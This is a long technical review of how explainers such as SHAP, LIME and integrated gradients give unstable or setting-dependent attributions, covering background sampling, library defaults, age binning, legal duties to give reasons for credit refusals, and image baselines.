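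The Euclidean distance did not reveal any of this, because the share of run pairs above its threshold rounded to zero for every dataset and model. The distance can be tiny even when the ranking changes. If two features have attributions of 0.031 and 0.030 in one run and swap values in the next, the distance is only 0.0014, but a different feature may enter the top three.

The threshold was also very lenient. The researchers' formula gives a minimum of about 0.125 for ten features, but on Give Me Some Credit, the average distance between an explanation from 100 random rows and one from the full training data was only 0.006 to 0.010. Most borrowers in this dataset repay, so most predicted risks and attributions are probably small, and two explanations can differ completely without reaching 0.125.

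The threshold for the top three features has the opposite problem. On German Credit it is 0.298, but replacing even one of the three features gives a Jaccard distance of 0.5. Any replacement therefore exceeds the threshold, and the percentages in the table are just the share of pairs whose top three features differ. The comparison with random rankings adds nothing to these percentages, though this doesn't make them wrong.

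Explanations were generally more stable when the model was confident, but on Give Me Some Credit, confident predictions could have less stable rankings than uncertain ones. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the attributions there are small and close together, so a little sampling error is enough to reorder them. Changing the value function doesn't remove the instability. On Diabetes, the leading feature differed in 5 to 6 per cent of run pairs with conditional attributions and 7 to 9 per cent with interventional ones.

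### Larger and steadier backgrounds

Repeated runs agree more often when SHAP uses more background rows. On Give Me Some Credit, going from 100 random rows to 1,600 reduced the share of run pairs with different top three features from 49 to 19 per cent. On Diabetes, using all 313 training rows reduced it to zero. On German Credit, 9 to 13 per cent of pairs still differed with all 790 training rows, because KernelSHAP tried only 1,024 of the 65,536 coalitions.

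Hwang and colleagues couldn't control this second source of randomness, the choice of coalitions, because the setting meant to fix it had no effect. They therefore don't attribute all the variation to the background. This matters most for German Credit, the source of the opening example. The other datasets have at most ten features, so KernelSHAP could try every coalition, and the draw of background rows should account for nearly all the variation.

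The researchers also retrained the models with different random seeds while keeping the explainer's settings fixed. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than new background rows did on the two smaller datasets, and less on the two larger ones. But a retrained model is a different function, so a change in its explanation may be correct.

Clustering the training data with k-means made the explanations much more stable, but it also changed the quantity SHAP was estimating. This method replaces the training data with 100 typical rows, which need not match any real person. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those based on the full training data in 89 per cent of comparisons with k-means, 16 per cent with compression and 6 per cent with random rows. A lender who checked only whether repeated runs agreed would prefer k-means, even though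 its explanations were by far the least faithful to the full data.

The comparison with the full data is less reliable for the neural networks. Some of the compared runs implied different model outputs for the same person, differing by up to 0.216 for the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, so the background can't be the only cause of the differences. The decision tree's outputs matched, apart from rounding.

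Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting several runs instead of one. They needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to produce one explanation for each of 9,000 people, or roughly ten seconds per person. Repeating the runs is a heavy burden for a study, but a lender with a single refusal to explain could do it quickly. The lender could also average the runs. If each run tries every coalition, the average of five runs with 100 rows each equals the explanation from one run with all 500 rows. Averaging makes the result more accurate, and reporting the spread shows the applicant which reasons are uncertain.

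### Ten features by default

The SHAP library also has default settings that change explanations. Since version 0.47.0, released in March 2025, KernelSHAP has given non-zero attributions to at most ten features unless the user changes the setting. According to SHAP's documentation, earlier versions used a statistical criterion called AIC to select features if they had tried less than 20 per cent of the possible coalitions, and otherwise kept every feature.

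By default, the program tries $2d+2048$ coalitions for $d$ features, which is enough to try every possible coalition for up to 11 features. Under the old rule, feature selection began at 14 features, where the default number first falls below 20 per cent of all possible coalitions, but under the new rule it begins at 11.

For a model with 30 features, KernelSHAP by default samples 2,108 of about 1.07 billion coalitions and gives nonzero attributions to at most ten features. Those attributions must still add up to the full difference between the applicant's output and the average. Suppose the model adds up 30 independent features, and each raises this applicant's risk by 0.02 above the average. The correct attribution is 0.02 for every feature. With the default limit, ten features share the total of 0.6, so they receive 0.06 on average, three times the correct value, and the other 20 appear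 to play no part. More samples would not correct this, because the limit of ten would remain.

The ten-feature limit does less harm when a few features account for nearly all of the output. A short list is easier to read, but a program could produce one without inflating the numbers by calculating all 30 attributions and displaying only the ten largest. To get all 30 from KernelSHAP, a user can set `l1_reg="num_features(30)"`.

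Hwang and colleagues tested the ten-feature setting on heart arrhythmia data with 278 features and 84 patients in the test set. The top three features differed in 78 to 84 per cent of run pairs. In most of the pairs that differed, at least one top-three feature from one run had an attribution of zero in the other. The average Jaccard index for the selected features was about 0.35, equivalent to two runs sharing roughly five of their ten features. The experiment can't separate the effects of the background, the coalitions and the selection rule, but it shows that a zero from this setting is weak evidence that the model ignored a feature.

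Users were warned of the change long before it happened. According to the notes for version 0.28.0, published around 2019, ten features would eventually become the default. A warning in a tutorial for Contextual AI, an open-source toolkit, gave the version as 0.29. The change took effect about six years later, but SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) don't list it among the changes for 0.47.0. Someone who upgraded and read only those notes could get different explanations without knowing why.

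Other programs still document the old rule as their default. Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, part of the Alibi explanation library, uses AIC under the same 20 per cent condition. The version from RAPIDS, a set of libraries for graphics processors, also defaults to `"auto"`.

### A hundred background rows by default

SHAP may also discard most of the background data that a user supplies. The library fills in missing features with a component called a masker. According to SHAP's documentation, the standard masker for tables keeps at most 100 background rows, drawn at random if the user passes more. The masker that groups related features has the same limit. This limit affects users who pass a table to the general `shap.Explainer` interface, because the library then builds a masker with default settings.

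The older `KernelExplainer` interface, by contrast, can take the whole training set as background, according to its documentation. In the Contextual AI tutorial, an older version accepts 891 rows and only warns that using so many could be slow.

It is less clear what happens with tree models. In a 2024 GitHub discussion, a user reported that `TreeExplainer` always cut the background to 100 rows. A maintainer replied that it shouldn't and asked for a reproducible example. If the user was right, someone who followed the documentation's advice to use up to 1,000 rows could have received results based on 100 without noticing.

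Repeating a run with SHAP's default settings does not show how much the explanation depends on which rows were sampled. The sampling function uses random seed 0 unless the user changes it, so it selects the same 100 rows every time. The seed determines positions in the table, not particular people, so sorting the table differently can change the explanation. Updating SHAP can also change it, because version 0.42 stopped drawing the same row more than once. The documentation warns that results may differ even with the same seed.

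A sample of 100 rows can be too small to rank features reliably. Suppose two yes/no features each add 0.2 to the predicted risk, and a refused applicant has a "yes" for both. In the full data, 30 per cent of people have a "yes" for the first feature and 35 per cent for the second, independently of each other. The correct attributions are then $0.2\times0.70=0.14$ and $0.2\times0.65=0.13$. About one in five draws of 100 rows puts the features in the wrong order, compared with fewer than one in a hundred draws of 1,000 rows.

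A user who knows the limit exists can raise it by building the masker explicitly, for example with `shap.maskers.Independent(X, max_samples=1000)`. In *improve transparency concerning background samples*, the maintainer CloseChoice (2024) proposed a visible warning. A reviewer objected that subsampling happens in most runs and that constant warnings would annoy users, and preferred an INFO message, which Python doesn't display by default. CloseChoice thought users should at least receive some notice and ideally choose the limit themselves.

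Version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, added the INFO message, but most users will probably never see it because it appears only when detailed logging is turned on. The notes for the first pre-release of SHAP 0.53.0 list no change to the limit of 100 rows or to KernelSHAP's limit of ten features.

For a model with 30 features and a background table of 5,000 rows, the defaults have these effects:

| Interface | Background rows used | Features with non-zero attributions |
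|---|---|---|
| `KernelExplainer` before 0.47.0 | 5,000 | number chosen by AIC |
| `KernelExplainer` since 0.47.0 | 5,000 | at most 10 |
| `shap.Explainer`, given the table | 100 | up to 30 |

Switching between the two current interfaces therefore changes both the background and the number of features in the explanation. If a report's only description of its method is "we used SHAP", readers can't tell which of these procedures produced its numbers.

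The results of the R package *kernelshap* now include the background rows and weights behind the attributions, according to the change log from ModelOriented, which develops R packages for explaining models. A reader who receives the full result can see the comparison group without reconstructing it from the settings.

### The legal duty to give reasons

The law often requires lenders to explain a refusal. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to a statement of the specific principal reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The regulation's official commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to be helpful. A lender following that advice would show only the top of a SHAP ranking, where the German Credit runs disagreed.

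The commentary doesn't require lenders to use any one method to select the reasons. For credit scoring systems, it describes two acceptable methods. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed. In SHAP's terms, these two comparison groups are different backgrounds. Merrick and Taly's loan example showed that a similar choice can determine whether income and debt appear among the reasons.

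The commentary also allows other methods if their results are substantially similar to those of either method. Two lists with no feature in common could hardly both be similar to the same correct list, so the instability in the German Credit example could be a legal problem as well as a technical one. But the commentary doesn't specify how many background rows or coalitions a lender must use to avoid this instability.

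Other parts of the commentary do indirectly limit the choice of explainer. When a lender relies on a scoring system, the reasons must relate to factors the system scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. Conditional attributions can credit features the model doesn't use, so a lender who copied them into a refusal letter could name a factor that played no part in the score. KernelSHAP's limit of ten features leaves enough for four reasons, but the lender would still have to check that the limit hadn't removed a principal one.

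The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court required a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and held that a complex formula alone was not enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

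An attribution of 0.055 for savings is the amount of predicted risk that SHAP assigns to savings relative to the background. It doesn't directly show how much more the applicant would have needed to save to get the loan. A lender could answer the court's question by changing the savings figure and querying the model again, without choosing any background data.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and rely on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The person affected can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right was originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, including those that define which systems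 count as high-risk, so when a refused borrower can rely on Article 86 depends on the amended timetable. Neither Article 86 nor the GDPR prescribes an explainer, a comparison group or a number of samples.

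## Grouping ages into bins before explaining a prediction

According to *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026), lenders often group ages or incomes into ranges before passing them to a credit-scoring model, and they choose the ranges using expert judgement, regulatory conventions or a search through the data. Unlike the quartile bins that LIME makes, these ranges are set before the explainer runs, but they can still change the explanation.

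In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Parv Patel measured how much grouping ages into bins changes the explanation of a prediction. Patel trained a random forest on Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census, to predict from 12 features whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Patel then kept the forest fixed and added a step before it that replaces each age with the midpoint of its bin. The six versions of this step used 3, 5 or 10 bins, either equally wide or holding about equal numbers of people. Patel used KernelSHAP and LIME to explain the forest's output for the same 120 people, with the original ages and with each version of the step. LIME's own quartile binning was turned off because it would have grouped the original ages too.

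The bins can be crude. Three bins of equal width, for example, replace every age below 41.3 with 29.2 and every age from 41.3 to 65.7 with 53.5, which puts people aged 40 and 42 about 24 years apart.

### Rerunning the explainers with nothing changed

Patel first measured how much sampling error alone changes the attribution of age, by explaining the original ages several times with different random seeds. For the typical person, the attribution changed by 0.00036 between two runs of KernelSHAP and by 0.00226 between two runs of LIME. A change after binning counts only if it is larger than this noise level for the same explainer.

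KernelSHAP's attributions are in units of predicted probability, while LIME's are slopes per standard deviation of the feature. The table therefore also gives each explainer's changes as multiples of its own noise level.

| Age bins | SHAP change | Multiple of SHAP's noise | LIME change | Multiple of LIME's noise | Class changed | Large SHAP change, same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 0.0215 | 59 | 0.0073 | 3.2 | 5.8% | 94% |
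| 5, equal width | 0.0033 | 9.1 | 0.0013 | 0.59 | 1.7% | 73% |
| 10, equal width | 0.0012 | 3.4 | 0.0001 | 0.06 | 0.8% | 52% |
| 3, equal numbers | 0.0062 | 17 | 0.0026 | 1.15 | 1.7% | 90% |
| 5, equal numbers | 0.0036 | 9.9 | 0.0022 | 0.99 | 3.3% | 85% |
| 10, equal numbers | 0.0009 | 2.4 | 0.0002 | 0.10 | 0.8% | 45% |

The change from binning exceeded the method's own noise level in all six conditions for KernelSHAP, but in only two for LIME, and narrowly in one of those. Without the control, a researcher could have reported that binning affected LIME in all six conditions, since none of the changes was zero.

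A change in LIME's output may be real even if it is below the noise level. Patel used the same random draws before and after binning, which cancels much of the sampling error and makes even a change of 0.0001 measurable. The noise level comes from runs with different draws, so someone who ran LIME once before binning and once after, with fresh draws, couldn't tell a change below that level from chance.

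The score of six to two also depends on how many queries each explainer made. KernelSHAP tried 1,500 coalitions with 40 background rows each, or about 60,000 queries per explanation, while LIME made 5,000. Noise usually falls in proportion to the square root of the number of queries, so 60,000 perturbations would reduce LIME's noise level to about 0.00065. If the changes in the table stayed the same, LIME would then pass in four conditions instead of two.

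Another reason KernelSHAP's noise level is probably too low is that Patel describes drawing new coalitions for each run but not new background rows. Hwang and colleagues found in their loan data that new background rows can change the leading features. If the attribution of age relative to a single background row had a standard deviation of 0.1 across rows, the average over 40 rows would vary by about 0.016 from one draw of rows to the next. Only the largest change in the table exceeds that.

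The noise levels don't affect how the sizes of the two explainers' changes compare. To put both explainers on one scale, Patel divided each attribution by the total size of all the person's attributions. On that scale, KernelSHAP's change was 3 to 14 times as large as LIME's.

### Large changes with the same prediction

Binning hardly affected the forest's predictions. The predicted class changed for one to seven of the 120 people, and the AUC on the full test set never fell below 0.910, compared with 0.914 for the original ages. Yet 45 to 94 per cent of people had a large change in SHAP's age attribution while their class stayed the same. A developer who checks only accuracy after changing the data preparation will not notice these changes in attribution.

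A change counts as "large" if it is larger than 95 per cent of the changes between reruns of KernelSHAP. Judging from the table, that threshold is about 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point of predicted probability, so many of the large changes with ten bins are too small to matter in practice. With three equally wide bins, however, the typical change was 0.0215, about four times the typical change in the forest's output. Since the attributions must add up to the output minus the average output, other attributions or the average must have changed too.

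The predicted probability can change even when the predicted class doesn't, because the class changes only when the probability crosses a threshold. People whose probability changed more also tended to have larger changes in SHAP's age attribution, with a rank correlation between 0.42 and 0.76 (1 would mean that both changes rank people in the same order). For LIME, the correlation was about 0.1.

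Binning ages barely changed the rankings of the features. The median rank correlation between a person's ranking before and after binning was at least 0.979 in every condition, and at least half of the people kept the same top three features. For LIME, rerunning the explainer on the original ages changed the rankings more than binning did. Binning would therefore usually leave a lender's list of the main reasons for a refusal unchanged, but it would change the number given for how much age contributed.

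Even so, age itself moved at least one place for 80 per cent of people under SHAP with three equally wide bins. LIME's median $R^2$ stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 throughout, so checking it would not have revealed the changes.

### A rounded person and a rounded background

The age in a KernelSHAP perturbation is always a copy of somebody's age, either the explained person's or that of someone in the background data. Rounding it after KernelSHAP has combined the two people's features gives the same row as rounding both ages first. Patel concludes that

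$$\text{KernelSHAP}(f\circ q,\;x,\;B)=\text{KernelSHAP}(f,\;q(x),\;q(B)),$$

where $f$ is the forest, $q$ is the rounding step, $x$ is the person and $B$ is the background data. On the left, the rounding happens just before the forest, as in the experiment. On the right, KernelSHAP explains the original forest for a person with a rounded age, against background rows with rounded ages. The two sides are equal for any given set of coalitions, and a check on 12 people found a difference of exactly zero.

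If a model adds 0.01 to its output for every year of age, the attribution of age for a 40-year-old compared with a single background person aged 42 is $0.01\times(40-42)=-0.02$. Grouping ages into three equally wide bins replaces 40 with 29.2 and 42 with 53.5, so the attribution becomes $0.01\times(29.2-53.5)$, or about −0.24. Both attributions are correct for the ages used to calculate them.

The changes in SHAP's attributions therefore don't come from the explainer alone. Freezing the forest keeps its trees the same, but binning changes the inputs it receives, and it may respond to them differently. Patel considers this the study's main limitation and points out that no experiment with a frozen model and binned inputs can separate the two causes.

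Changing the units of age doesn't cause this problem. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2021) proves that conditional Shapley values stay the same under smooth, reversible rescaling, such as from years to months, if the model is adjusted to accept the rescaled values. Rounding ages into bins is not reversible, because a rounded age of 29.2 could stand for any age from 17 to 41.

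The identity fails for LIME because LIME draws new ages instead of copying existing ones. If it draws an age of 36, the experiment's rounding step sends 29.2 to the forest, but LIME fits its line as if the forest's output belonged to age 36. If the data is rounded first and the rounding step is removed, the forest receives the exact age LIME draws. Patel ran LIME both ways, and the coefficients differed by up to 0.016.

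This difference may also explain why LIME reacted less. Rounding turns a steady rise in the output into a staircase, and a line fitted across several steps has almost the same slope as before. If the model is a straight line in age, the ages are evenly spread and all perturbations have equal weight, then $k$ equally wide bins multiply the fitted slope by

$$1-\frac{1}{k^2}.$$

The slope of LIME's line for age falls by 11 per cent with three bins, 4 per cent with five and 1 per cent with ten. SHAP's attribution can change much more for someone near the edge of a bin, because using three bins can shift that person's age by 12 years. But if LIME's neighbourhood were narrow enough to fit inside one bin, its line would be flat and it would attribute nothing to age. LIME's apparent robustness may therefore come from its wide kernel, and Patel proposes narrowing the kernel to test this.

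Patel offers two other possible explanations. One is that SHAP has to divide any change in the output among the features, whereas LIME's line can absorb it in the intercept. The other is that LIME's larger sampling error may hide part of the effect. The experiment can't show which of the three explanations is correct.

The value that replaces the ages in each bin also matters. With five equally wide bins, using the median age instead of the midpoint raised KernelSHAP's change by a third and cut LIME's to a fifth, both on the common scale.

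### Larger shifts in an earlier study

An earlier study, *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025), found much larger shifts in SHAP's rankings. It used census data from Virginia to predict the incomes of 46,144 people and whether 25,524 people had public health insurance. The first experiments grouped ages into bins in different ways and trained a new XGBoost model for each grouping. In the income data, age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking. Where age had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places. The income data have only eight features, so a move of 20 places is possible only if the ranking counts individual categories as separate features.

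The second set of experiments tested whether a dishonest company could use binning to hide its reliance on age from an auditor. A search program tried 300 sets of bin edges to push age as far down the ranking as possible, while keeping the explanations consistent with the original predictions for at least as many people as equally wide bins did. In the income data, the share of consistent explanations ranged from 89 per cent with two bins to 95 per cent with six. With two bins, the attributions implied a different class from the original prediction for about one person in nine, which a careful auditor could notice.

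Race was easier to hide. In the insurance data, merging White and Black people into one category reduced the importance of race to almost zero, and 98 per cent of explanations remained consistent.

It isn't clear whether the model stayed fixed in these attacks. Hwang, Bell and colleagues describe training it on the original data and changing only the explainer's input, but in their formal definition of the attack, the model is trained on the binned feature. If they retrained it, part of the change in the explanations may correctly reflect a change in the model.

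The figures for race have another problem. The model receives race as several yes/no columns, and the researchers added up these columns' attributions. Amoukou and colleagues show that, for conditional attributions, such a sum generally differs from the attribution the feature would receive as a single unit, and can have the opposite sign. Patel avoided this by giving the explainers one column per feature.

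The rankings may have been much steadier in Patel's experiment because it kept the forest fixed, ranked only 12 features and reported medians, whereas the 20-place change is an extreme case. Retraining may explain part of the gap. When Patel trained a second forest on ages in five bins with equal numbers of people, SHAP's attribution changed about twice as much as with the fixed forest, though this test covered only 60 people.

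The dataset also matters, and Patel tested one feature in one dataset with one type of model. Locci, Di Caro and colleagues, in *Explainability of the Effects of Non-perturbative Data Protection in Supervised Classification*, replaced ages and four other features with broader categories to protect people's privacy, and retrained their models. On the Adult data, age fell from first place to last in SHAP's ranking for a random forest, but the forest's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell only from 0.85 to 0.83. On diabetes data, the rankings barely changed. *Privacy and Explainability* (2022) reports that moderate protection left Shapley values largely intact on three datasets, with linear models affected most. That paper mostly studied added noise and averaging over similar records.

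Data can't always be left unbinned. Amoukou and colleagues sort each continuous feature into ten bins before estimating conditional attributions, because precise values rarely match between rows. More bins preserve more detail but leave fewer matching rows. In a test on credit card fraud, *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) found that SHAP no longer produced an explanation when there were many bins.

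## Image classifiers: segments, baselines and added noise

A 224-by-224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, too many for LIME to treat each one as a feature. LIME therefore groups the pixels into segments before it explains why a network gave the photograph a certain label. As with the age bins, this grouping can change the explanation while the network stays the same. Gradient-based methods can score every pixel separately, but they depend on other choices, such as a reference image or an amount of random noise.

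### LIME's segments and replacement colours

*What does LIME really see in images?*, by Damien Garreau and Dina Mardaoui, derives a formula for LIME's results on images.

1. An algorithm called quickshift groups nearby pixels of similar colour into segments. The photographs in one of the paper's experiments had about 60 segments on average.
2. LIME makes 1,000 altered photographs. In each, it replaces every segment with probability one half, filling it with the segment's own average colour.
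3. LIME queries the network on each altered photograph and fits its usual weighted linear function, here to the segments' presence or absence.
4. The user sees the five segments with the largest positive coefficients.

With the package's default cosine distance, a photograph that has lost half of its segments still has about half the weight of the original. (The figure of $10^{-70}$ in the analysis by Tan and colleagues is for a distance that counts missing segments.) Most altered photographs lose roughly half of their segments, so their weights are similar and the weighting has little effect. The wide-kernel formula for tables therefore also applies here, and a segment's coefficient is roughly the average output with the segment minus the average output without it.

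Garreau and Mardaoui apply their theory to a simple shape detector, which outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. Suppose LIME replaces segments with black. If the whole shape lies in one segment, that segment gets a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0, which is the ideal result. If the shape extends over $p$ segments, the detector needs all of them. When one of them is present, the other $p-1$ are also present with probability $1/2^{p-1}$, so each segment gets a coefficient of

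$$\frac{1}{2^{p-1}} .$$

If the shape lies within one segment, that segment gets a coefficient of 1. If it spans two segments, each gets 0.5, even when the second contains only a few of the shape's pixels. If it spans four, each gets 0.125, so the total falls to 0.5. A segment's coefficient therefore depends partly on where quickshift draws its borders.

Smaller segments can locate the shape more precisely, but they make the result noisier. If the shape spans eight segments, only about four of the 1,000 altered photographs contain all of it. The detector outputs 0 for the rest, so the explanation depends on which other segments happen to be present in those four.

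The replacement colour can change the sign of a segment's coefficient. For linear models, Garreau and Mardaoui show that LIME's coefficient for a segment is the sum over its pixels of the model's coefficient times the difference between the pixel and its replacement. Suppose a model adds up the brightness of all pixels, from 0 for black to 1 for white, so its coefficients are all 1, and a segment consists of two pixels with values of 0.9 and 0.7. With black as the replacement, LIME's coefficient is $0.9+0.7=1.6$. With white, it is $-0.1-0.3=-0.4$. With LIME's default, the segment's average colour of 0.8, it is $0.1-0.1=0$. For this model, the default gives zero for every segment of every picture, because replacing pixels with their average doesn't change their total brightness.

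A similar problem can occur with real networks. If a segment is almost uniform, such as a patch of clear sky, filling it with its average colour barely changes the photograph. Its coefficient will then be close to zero even if the network relies on that segment. Quickshift looks for uniform segments, and smaller segments are usually more uniform, so segment size also affects how much the default replacement removes.

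### Integrated gradients

A gradient shows how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter, but it can be zero for a pixel that matters. Take the function $f(x)=\min(x,1)$, which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 instead of 1 if $x$ were 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, address this problem with integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients on the way from a baseline to the input:

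$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $x'$ is the baseline, often a black image, and $i$ is a pixel. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the image moves in a straight line from the baseline to the photograph. The integral is the average gradient along this path, and the method multiplies it by the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value. For $f(x)=\min(x,1)$ with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the average gradient is one half, so the attribution is $2\times\tfrac12=1$.

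A program approximates the integral by taking the gradient at a limited number of steps. For $f(x)=x^2$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the exact attribution is 1. Taking the gradient at the end of each of $m$ equal steps gives $(m+1)/m$, which is 2 with one step, 1.05 with 20 and 1.003 with 300. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to bring the error within 5 per cent. Like sampling error, this error shrinks with more computing. A user can easily check the size of the error, because the exact attributions always add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness.

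Using more steps does not remove the effect of the baseline. Suppose a picture has two pixels, the first black and the second white, so the input is $(0,1)$. The model adds their brightness, so $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_2$. Both gradients are 1 everywhere, so each pixel's attribution is its value minus its baseline value.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Attribution of the black pixel | Attribution of the white pixel |
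|---|---|---|---|
| Black, $(0,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grey, $(0.5,0.5)$ | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| White, $(1,1)$ | 2 | −1 | 0 |

With the black baseline, the explainer attributes the output's rise from 0 to 1 entirely to the white pixel. With the white baseline, it attributes the output's fall from 2 to 1 entirely to the black pixel.

The path from the baseline to the input also affects the attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at the input $(1,3)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$. Along the straight line, $x_1$ is always the smaller value, so it gets the whole attribution of 1. Shapley values give each feature one half. They concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective", but argue for the straight line because it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations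 of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness from other sets of axioms. These axioms don't determine which baseline to use.

Integrated gradients and LIME are more closely related than they appear. Garreau and Mardaoui added up the integrated gradients within each LIME segment, using LIME's replacement image as the baseline, and compared the top five segments with LIME's top five. For a network with one hidden layer, the average overlap (Jaccard index) was 0.99. For three large networks and more realistic photographs, it was between 0.35 and 0.43, or about three shared segments out of five. Choosing segments at random would give about 0.05. So the two methods often highlight partly different areas of a photograph, even when they use the same replacement colours.

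### Black pixels and shifted numbers

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues called the black image a natural baseline for object recognition, because the network's output for it is close to zero. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, object that a pixel with the same colour as the baseline always gets an attribution of zero. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale can't count towards the label "killer whale". They describe the same problem in medical records, where a blood sugar of zero would be fatal but gets no attribution if the baseline is also zero.

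In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues showed that the colour a baseline represents can depend on how the pixels are coded. They built two networks that give the same outputs for the same pictures of handwritten digits. The first takes pixel values between 0 and 1, and the second takes values between −1 and 0. An adjustment in the second network's first layer cancels the shift, so the two networks also have identical gradients. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros still gave different heat maps, because zero is black in the first coding and white in the second. This is the difference between the first and last rows of the table above. When the researchers used the darkest value in the data as the baseline, the heat maps agreed.

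They also added a checkerboard pattern to every picture and again adjusted the network to cancel it. The checkerboard then appeared in the integrated gradients heat maps for every baseline they tried. It would have disappeared if they had also added it to the baseline, because the method depends on the difference between the picture and the baseline. So the baseline has to go through the same preparation as the picture. Many image networks subtract an average colour from their inputs, and for these a baseline of zeros is grey, not black.

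Sturmfels and colleagues compare several alternatives to a single colour:

- The image farthest from the photograph in colour avoids zero attributions, but it contains a lot of information about the photograph and so doesn't represent missing information.
- A blurred copy favours fine detail, because pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change.
- Random noise may happen to match some pixels, which then get almost no attribution.
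- Averaging over many training images, the counterpart of SHAP's background data, avoids these problems but takes more samples to settle.

### Tests that need a baseline of their own

Researchers can compare baselines with a deletion test, in which a program replaces the pixels with the highest attributions first and records how quickly the network's output for the label falls. Sturmfels and colleagues ran such tests on 1,000 photographs and did not name a best baseline. Training images and uniform noise did well, but the blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them.

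In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared more than 15 explainers on ResNet-50, an image network, and found that the ranking changed substantially depending on what the test replaced pixels with. They also proved that the ranking depends on the replacement for linear models. If the test replaces pixels with zeros, integrated gradients gets the best possible deletion score. If it adds uniform noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the photograph, get the best score. A researcher can therefore favour a method, perhaps unintentionally, by choosing the replacement.

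The reverse procedure, an insertion test, starts with an image made up only of replacement values and adds the most important pixels first. Its rankings were more stable, but Picard and colleagues don't consider it more reliable. About 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images very unlike those the network was trained on, so the test mostly measures how the network behaves on such images.

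*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports DiffID scores for three paths and three baselines, using 500 photographs and a smaller ResNet. DiffID is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

| Path from baseline to photograph | Zeros | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
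| Spectral | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The guided path, from *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), changes the least important pixels first. The spectral path goes from coarse structure to fine detail. The straight line's score nearly doubles when the baseline changes from zeros to a blurred copy. The spectral path's score varies least across baselines, which the paper presents as robustness. But different heat maps can get similar scores, and the guided path scores slightly higher than the others when the baseline is the average colour, so the best path still depends on the baseline.

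### What recent work recommends

Papers from 2025 and 2026 agree that the choice of baseline matters, but recommend very different baselines. *FRInGe* (2026) warns that the baseline is "not a benign implementation detail" and describes averaging over several baselines as a common remedy. Sarpong and Commey call the usual baseline of zeros "often pathological". Black pixels may be part of the object, and the first images along the path from zero may be unlike anything in the training data.

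Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, defend using a black image as the baseline. They compare it with measuring a car's speed relative to the road, and argue that people and models both understand pictures through pixel values, for which zero is the implicit reference. They measure a network's outputs relative to its output for the black image, which they don't claim is neutral, since an object detector still returns boxes and class scores for it. This makes the calculation consistent but doesn't solve the problem with the killer whale.

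Picard and colleagues argue that the right replacement depends on the network. They found that networks often confidently assign a class to an image made only of replacement values, so an image that looks empty to a person may not be neutral for the network. They recommend computing an image for which the network's last layer receives only zeros, and using it as the replacement for every photograph. They designed this method for deletion and insertion tests, but suggest that explainers that mask parts of an image could benefit too.

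Others want the baseline to represent a different label. In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) recommend the nearest point on the decision boundary that still lies within the range of the data. They tested this only on synthetic data, including simulated brain images. They cite positive attributions as one advantage, but this choice of baseline also limits what the attributions can reveal. For the two-pixel model $x_1+x_2$, the shortest way to the boundary changes both pixels by the same amount. If this change stays within the allowed pixel values, the two pixels share the credit equally, whether they are black or white. Morasso and colleagues therefore advise looking at the average gradients and the differences from the baseline separately.

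*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains networks that detect tumours in microscope slides, using patches from tumour-free slides as the baseline. It rejects a baseline of zeros, which may have an unintended meaning in the network's internal coding, and the dataset average, which often favours the more common class. The tumour-free baseline suits a pathologist who wants to know what distinguishes a slide from healthy tissue.

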